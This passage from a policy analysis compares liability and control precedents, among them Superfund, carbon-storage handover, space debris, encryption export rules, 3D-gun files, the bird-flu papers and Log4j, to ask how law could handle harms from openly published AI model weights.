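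In 2021 Congress provided about $4.7 billion for this work, according to the National Academies. At $71,000 a well, that would pay for about 66,000 wells, fewer than half of the documented orphaned wells. More keep appearing. S&P Global reports that Texas had a record 12,345 orphaned wells in May 2026, up from 11,000 in late 2025, even though it was plugging dozens every month. Ohio added 921 in 2025 and sealed 480.

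### Superfund and the companies that remain

Bonds cannot help with land that companies polluted before anyone required a bond. The United States deals with such land through a 1980 law, the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, better known as Superfund. It makes four groups liable for clean-up: a site's present owners and operators, those who owned or ran it when the waste arrived, companies that arranged to send waste there, and carriers that chose the site. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not have to prove that they were careless. The liability is retroactive, so a company may have to pay for dumping that was legal at the time.

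If there is no reasonable way to divide the harm, each polluter is liable for the whole cost. Suppose a clean-up costs $40 million and four companies sent equal amounts of waste, but two have gone bankrupt. The EPA can recover the full cost from the other two. Lawyers call the bankrupt companies' half the orphan share, and the EPA can agree in a settlement to cover part of it with public money. If the EPA finds no solvent polluter, the public pays for everything. Taxes on oil and chemicals originally provided much of this public money. They lapsed at the end of 1995, and Congress did not revive them until 2021 and 2022.

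Superfund has made companies pay for many clean-ups that taxpayers would otherwise have funded, but it has led to much litigation. A 1992 RAND study found that 88% of insurers' Superfund spending went on transaction costs such as legal disputes, compared with 21% for a group of very large industrial companies. Large polluters also sued small businesses for contributions, until Congress exempted most of those that had sent only tiny amounts of waste.

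### Carbon storage and the planned departure of the operator

Carbon dioxide stored underground has to stay there for far longer than most companies exist. The EU's Directive 2009/31/EC therefore plans for the operator's departure from the beginning. The operator must have financial security in place before injecting any gas. After closing the site, it continues to monitor it and correct any leaks. Under Article 18 the state takes over when four conditions are met:

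- All available evidence indicates that the gas will remain completely and permanently contained.
- A minimum period has passed since closure. The authority sets its length, which must be at least 20 years unless the evidence of containment convinces the authority sooner.
- The operator has sealed the site and removed the injection equipment.
- The operator has made the payment required by Article 20, which must cover at least the expected cost of 30 years of monitoring.

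The operator has to give evidence that the gas is contained, showing at least that it is behaving as the operator's models predicted, that there is no detectable leak, and that the site is becoming more stable. After the transfer, the state can recover further costs only if the operator was at fault, for example by hiding information or being negligent. The state therefore bears the risk of an expensive leak that nobody could have predicted. The scheme is largely untested because commercial storage in the EU has barely begun. A site that closed today would normally remain the operator's responsibility until at least 2046.

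### Space debris and the launching state

A satellite can also outlast the company that owned it. The Liability Convention of 1972 places responsibility on the "launching state", which is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If there are several launching states, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. A launching state keeps this status even if the satellite stops working or its owner goes bankrupt.

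Under the Space Liability Convention, the launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million. For damage in space, the victim has to prove fault. When a dead Russian satellite and a working American one collided in 2009, neither country brought a claim under the convention.

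Governments also impose duties before launch. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links, decided that operators in low orbit must dispose of their satellites within five years of the end of a mission, down from a previous guideline of 25 years. Licence applicants must explain how they will do this, but the plan may still fail. Dish Network had committed to moving its EchoStar-7 satellite 300 kilometres above its working orbit, but the satellite ran short of fuel and rose only about 122 kilometres. In 2023 Dish agreed to pay a $150,000 penalty, the FCC's first over space debris, but nobody could move the satellite any further.

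Space debris resembles published weights more closely than the other hazards do, because it can multiply. One collision may create thousands of fragments, most of them too small to track. The European Space Agency estimates that there are more than 1.2 million pieces larger than a centimetre, but surveillance networks track only about 40,000 objects. The comparison is limited, because each collision destroys or damages the objects involved and atmospheric drag gradually brings down the lowest fragments.

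### Which devices could apply to published weights?

Governments could adapt all four of the main devices, but none would give anyone control over private copies of a model:

| Device | Physical example | Possible version for open weights | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance payment | Well bonds | A payment or insurance before release | Pay for the removal of every copy |
| Registration | Numbered radioactive sources | A record of major releases, their developers and large hosts | Locate private copies |
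| Liability for past parties | Superfund, launching states | Claims against developers, modifiers and hosts for their own decisions | Make an insolvent or unidentified party pay |
| State takeover | Carbon storage | A public body that tests the model and issues warnings | Monitor or shut down private copies |

A payment before release would ensure that some money was available even if the developer later went bankrupt. An authority can easily set the right bond for a well because it can estimate the cost of plugging the well, and it can return the bond when the work is finished. Nobody knows what the misuse of a model will cost. In the earlier example, a release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and few companies could provide a bond that large. If developers instead paid the expected harm of $50 million per release into a shared fund, 100 such releases would raise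 $5 billion. That would cover only a tenth of the cost of one disaster, so a government would have to guarantee the rest.

Collecting money for specific protective work might be better. For example, before Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, a regulator could have required it to help pay for fixing the most serious vulnerabilities the model had helped to find. Software maintainers can estimate the cost of such work and tell when they have finished.

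European authorities can keep track of high-activity radioactive sources partly because there are only about 30,700 of them. Nobody could keep a similar register of every copy of a model, but a register of the most capable releases would be manageable. It would be worth including an annual return from each developer. If a developer stopped sending one, the authority would know that nobody may be reading incident reports about its models any more.

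Superfund and the Liability Convention suit open weights because they hold a company or state responsible for what it did in the past, whether or not it still has control. If a victim could show that a particular derivative model caused the harm, joint liability would let them claim the full amount from any solvent company in the chain whose own conduct contributed to it. Such a law should exempt hobbyists and other minor contributors from the start, so that large companies cannot bring them into lawsuits as they did under Superfund.

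Joint liability is much harder to justify when the victim can't tell which of three models an attacker used. A company that pays for a Superfund clean-up has at least some connection with the site, but two of the three developers would have had no connection with the attack. Retroactive liability is also questionable for models that are already public, such as K3.1 Pro. It might raise money for victims, but it could not change the decision to publish, and the developer could fairly object that it had relied on the law at the time.

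A rule modelled on the launching-state rule in space law would make governments pay for harm abroad from models published on their territory. This would help victims who cannot collect money from Moonshot or Z.AI, and it would give governments a strong reason to check models before release. But both China and the United States would have to agree to it. An AI model used in an attack may also leave no evidence to identify it, unlike Cosmos 954, which Canada could identify from its wreckage.

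*State takeover.* If Moonshot closed in 2028, a public body could continue testing K3.1 Pro with new tools, receive incident reports and warn software companies about new dangers. It would need material that only Moonshot has, such as unpublished test results and records of the training data. The law would have to require developers to deposit this material before release, because a bankrupt company might lose it or have nobody left to hand it over. The law should also let the state recover its costs from a developer that had concealed a bad result, as the carbon storage directive does.

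The directive's test of long-term stability would not work for a model. An operator can show that stored gas is settling, but a model may become more dangerous when somebody retrains it or connects it to a new tool, so even 20 years without an incident would not prove that it was safe. Crews finish their work once they have plugged a well or removed the contaminated soil, whereas the public body responsible for K3.1 Pro would have to keep working until the model's dangerous skills no longer mattered. That makes it hard to calculate what Moonshot should pay in advance.

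## What has worked when the hazard was information that anyone can copy?

An authority can plug an abandoned well or dig up contaminated soil because each is in one place. Model weights are files that anyone can copy, so closer precedents are other files and texts that governments have considered dangerous, such as encryption software, designs for 3D-printed guns and two papers on bird flu. The Log4j flaw of 2021 is also relevant because nearly everyone wanted a widely copied file fixed, but nobody controlled all the copies.

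### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, the US government classed encryption products as munitions and required exporters to get a separate licence specifying the product and the customer. Diffie and Landau (2005) judge in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that this policy held back the spread of encryption for forty of its fifty years. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the policy's success.

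US export rules on encryption worked because they targeted manufacturers. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a separate, stronger version for the home market would have been expensive and would have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior. The export rules therefore also weakened the encryption that companies sold to Americans.

A 1992 deal allowed quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit message in about a month. At that speed, a 56-bit message would have taken about 5,500 years. The government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products in 1998, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. Fixed thresholds in AI law, such as the AI Act's 10^25 calculations, could similarly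 go out of date.

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program by Philip Zimmermann, was much harder to control than a company's product. It used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies spread over the internet. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, though he denied posting it online himself. *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*, a Los Angeles Times article, reported that he faced up to 51 months in prison. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996 without giving a reason. Critics pointed out that the technology was already circulating worldwide.

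Diffie and Landau argue that open-source software undermined a policy designed for packaged products from identifiable companies. But they also give other reasons for the change: Internet commerce needed strong encryption, European governments were loosening their own controls, and the *Bernstein* case had raised the free-speech problem described earlier. The spread of copies was therefore only one of the reasons the government gave up the policy.

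In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed people to publish encryption source code without a review. Publishers had to send the government a copy or the web address by the time they published the code, but later users did not have to send anything. In 2011 the bureau's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, removed many publicly available ready-to-run programs from the export regulations. It reasoned in *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) that anyone could download such a program once it was public, so removing it from the rules would have no effect on export policy.

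Most publishers of encryption source code no longer even have to give notice. The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, requires notice only for source code that uses "non-standard cryptography". *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* says this generally means proprietary or unpublished methods.

The government kept more control over transactions and services with a known party. Under the 2000 rules, companies still needed a licence for many sales to foreign governments. A 1994 law required telephone carriers to build wiretapping into their networks. A carrier can perform a continuing duty because it runs its own network, much as an inference provider runs its own copy of a model.

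Encryption is an imperfect precedent because it mainly protects people. A National Research Council panel concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, which made it easier to abandon the controls. The same argument would not justify publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons. The notice rule would also need to change for model weights. Encryption publishers could notify officials as they published, which was too late for officials to do much. Notice several weeks before a model's release would give officials time to test it.

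### Designs for printed guns

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published files for 3D-printing the Liberator, a plastic handgun. Three days later the State Department demanded that it take them down, along with files for nine other gun components. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* explains that the department treated the files as technical data about weapons, and that exporting such data requires permission. Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times in two days.

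Popular Science's *Defense Distributed's Cody Wilson Takedown Notice* (2013) reported that copies of the 3D-printed gun files remained on Mega, a file-hosting service in New Zealand, and on the file-sharing site Pirate Bay. The download count showed that the takedown came too late, but it was a poor measure of danger. Motherboard's *After 100,000 Downloads, State Department Orders 3D-Printed Gun Files Taken Down* found no sign at the time that people were printing the guns.

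Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015. The next year, a federal appeals court refused to let it republish the files while the case continued, partly because files posted in the meantime would stay online even if the government won. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication. Defense Distributed put the files back on 27 July, but four days later a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. The government then moved most of these files from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. Since 2021, after more litigation, people have generally needed a Commerce licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet.

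American law therefore still restricts the files. The litigation decided who could lawfully upload them and under what conditions, but it did not affect the copies people had kept. The 2016 decision is still useful for AI because the court took into account that publication could not be undone.

Other laws apply to the gun itself. Federal law already banned making or possessing a gun that metal detectors cannot detect. Motherboard reported in 2013 that Representative Steve Israel was trying to use that law to ban printed guns. Congress renewed the law that December without the tougher changes he wanted. Since 2022, federal rules have required licensed dealers to put a serial number on any privately made gun they take into stock. New Jersey went further in 2018, making it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence or to distribute the files to residents who don't have one.

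A rule against making guns can work even after the design files have spread, as a Japanese case shows. In 2014 a court sentenced a man to two years in prison for making guns at home with a 3D printer. Police could seize the guns and prove what he had done, however many other people had the designs. But someone who prints a gun privately may not attract attention until after someone has been hurt. In December 2024, police arrested a suspect in the killing of the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare and reported finding a 3D-printed pistol on him.

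### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu in much the same way as people, so scientists use them to study it. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, although mild cases had probably gone uncounted. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

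In December, the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not order this, but the journals delayed publication. They could do so because only a fairly small group of authors, reviewers, editors and officials still had the full papers. In January 2012, leading flu researchers also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

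The board's plan required a way to give the missing details to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but nobody set one up in time. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing the papers in full. In March the board considered revised versions and new information, and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send his revised paper to the journal. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

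The delay gave people several months to reconsider, longer than the State Department had with the gun files. It does not show whether withholding the details would have worked for longer, because the board dropped the idea before anyone tried it. AI developers can restrict access more easily, since they can let vetted scientists use a hosted model without giving them the weights.

After the dispute, the US government put more emphasis on reviewing research earlier. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to check the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of risky experiment. From 2017, the health department reviewed the riskiest proposals before funding them. Reviewers can ask for a safer experiment at that stage, but once the paper is finished they can only try to limit who reads it.

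These policies worked mainly through conditions on government funding, so privately funded laboratories could largely avoid them. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments until officials had written a new policy. The order also required a strategy for research conducted without federal funding. Private companies train most of the leading AI models, so a government that wanted to review training plans would usually need a law rather than a condition on a grant.

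The comparison is also limited because a flu researcher normally has to say in advance what an experiment is meant to produce. AI developers are less able to do this, as Z.AI found with GLM-5.3's hacking ability. A review before training could examine the developer's plans for filtering data, securing the weights and publishing the model, but somebody would still have to test the trained model.

### Log4j and patching without an operator

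Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record what they do. Volunteers maintain it at the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, and companies have built it into a great many products. On 9 December 2021 the public learned of a flaw, Log4Shell, that could let an attacker take over a computer by getting Log4j to record specially written text. ITPro's *Log4j* reports nearly a million attempts to exploit the flaw in the first three days.

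Apache could publish a corrected version but could not install it for anyone. IBM quotes Apache's president, David Nalley, as saying the foundation had fixes out within two weeks. People who installed the first fix had to keep updating as Apache dealt with related problems. Sonatype's *Log4Shell Help for Central Publishers* (2021) lists further releases until 3 January 2022, including some for old versions of Java.

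Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main site from which developers download Java components, so it can see which versions they choose. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* reports that vulnerable versions made up about 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 and 13% in 2024. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* found that the share was still about 13% in 2025, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. It would have been about 7% if it had kept falling at the same proportional rate as between 2022 and 2024.

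Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* puts the share at 29% in India, 28% in China and 9% in the United States. Safe versions had been available for almost four years, so lack of a fix does not explain these figures.

These figures count downloads, and an automated system may download the same file many times. Sonatype also sells tools for managing such risks, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them. Veracode, another security company, counted applications instead. ITPro reports that in 2023 it found 38,278 applications using Log4j at 3,866 organisations. Only 2.8%, or about 1,070, had the original Log4Shell flaw. Another 3.8% used a version that fixed Log4Shell but had a different weakness. Neither company knows how many vulnerable copies exist.

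The Log4j case suggests that a volunteer organisation can persuade most users to replace a dangerous file, but some will keep the old one for years. Hospitals running Kimi K3.1 Pro might respond similarly if Moonshot fixed a fault that leaked patients' data, but criminals would keep whichever version was useful to them.

The repair worked by protecting the targets. Attackers knew about the flaw but could no longer use it against organisations that had updated. IBM notes that Iranian attackers still used Log4Shell to break into an unpatched server. Protecting targets can also reduce the harm from a hacking model that nobody can withdraw.

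Repositories could help reduce careless downloads of unsafe versions. Maven Central still supplies the vulnerable versions of Log4j, partly because removing them could break programs that depend on them. A site can instead warn users prominently or make them confirm that they want the old version. Hugging Face could do the same when a developer publishes a safer replacement for a model.

### The EU's open-source software steward

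Many organisations depend on free software such as Log4j, which may have no seller for a regulator to hold responsible. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) addresses this by setting security requirements for software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU, and by requiring manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities during a support period. The default period is five years, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, but it can differ for products with a shorter or longer expected life.

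Free and open-source software that its maker does not monetise is outside the manufacturer's rules. An organisation that looks after such software may instead be an "open-source software steward". OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) quotes the definition, which has four main conditions:

- The steward is a legal person, such as a foundation or company, and is not the product's manufacturer.
- It systematically supports the development of specific free and open-source products on a sustained basis.
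- The products are intended for commercial activities, such as use in other companies' products.
- The steward ensures that the products remain viable.

In the case of Log4j, Apache would probably qualify, but an individual volunteer who contributes code would not. Hosting code does not by itself make a repository a supplier.

Stewards' duties are deliberately light. They must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages developing software securely and handling vulnerabilities effectively, according to Prighter's *Obligations of open-source software stewards*. They must also cooperate with the authorities when asked. Unlike manufacturers, they do not face administrative fines, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

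Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, but most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. The reporting duties cover products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026).

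Stewards have narrower reporting duties. They must report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that they are involved in developing the software, and severe incidents only if the incidents affect systems they provide for its development. Apache would not have to identify every company that uses Log4j, but it might have to report an attack it learned about.

This light role is reasonable because the Act gives heavier duties to companies that put free components in their own products. These companies must check the components they choose and deal with vulnerabilities anywhere in the product, including in those components. If they find a flaw in a component, they must tell its maintainer and, where appropriate, share their fix. The volunteers who write a component therefore don't have to guarantee the safety of every product that uses it.

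### Could a steward be responsible for published weights?

The Act's definition of software makes this doubtful. Software has to consist of computer code, which can generally mean machine code or source code, according to a draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026). Machine code consists of instructions that a processor executes directly, and source code is written in a programming language. Weights are numbers rather than instructions, so they do not fit either description well. A developer that supplied the weights with a program to run them would be more likely to be supplying software.

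The open-source condition would also exclude many models. GLM-5.3's licence may be too restrictive to qualify, as it may be under the Product Liability Directive. Under the Act, developers are also expected to share source code openly, and a developer that withholds its training code and data may not have shared the equivalent of source code.

The Act can treat free software as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other services. Moonshot and Z.AI sell hosted versions of their models, so if their weights counted as software, the companies might be manufacturers, with the full set of duties. A non-profit such as the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models, is a better candidate for a steward.

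A larger problem is that the Act covers attacks on a product rather than attacks made with it. It counts a vulnerability as actively exploited when somebody has used it in a system without the owner's permission. If a criminal runs GLM-5.3 on their own computer to attack a hospital, they have permission to use that computer. The exploited flaw is in the hospital's software, so the software's manufacturer may have to file a report, but Z.AI would not.

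The steward rules also depend on somebody providing sustained support. If a developer stops supporting an old model and nobody takes over, the model has no steward even though people still have copies. Lawmakers could adapt the role to model weights by extending it to reports of serious misuse and naming the developer as steward for a minimum period. The role would be useful for sharing warnings and corrected versions with willing users.

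### Which acts can the law still control?

Gun laws can focus on making and possessing weapons because a file is harmless until someone uses it to make a gun. Whether this approach suits open weights depends on what else a person needs to cause harm:

| Misuse of a model | What the person needs besides the weights | What the law could control |
|---|---|---|
| Making a biological weapon | Biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill | Dangerous materials, laboratories and companies that make DNA to order |
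| Hacking | Enough computing power and a vulnerable target | Unauthorised access, rented computers and the security of likely targets |
| Making sexual deepfakes | Suitable hardware and usually a photograph of the victim | Making and sharing the images |

Controls on physical acts are most promising for biological weapons. Many companies that make DNA to order already check customers and look for dangerous sequences, and a government can require these checks whichever AI model a customer has used. The checks do not make it safe to publish a model that greatly helps with such weapons, because a determined group may find a supplier that does not check, and small laboratory machines that make DNA could let some buyers avoid suppliers.

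Hacking has no comparable physical step, since the attacker can do everything from a computer. It is already a crime, but an attacker in another country may have little fear of prosecution. Deepfakes are in between. The law can punish someone who shares an image even if police never identify the model that made it, although the victim may already have suffered by the time anyone finds the image.
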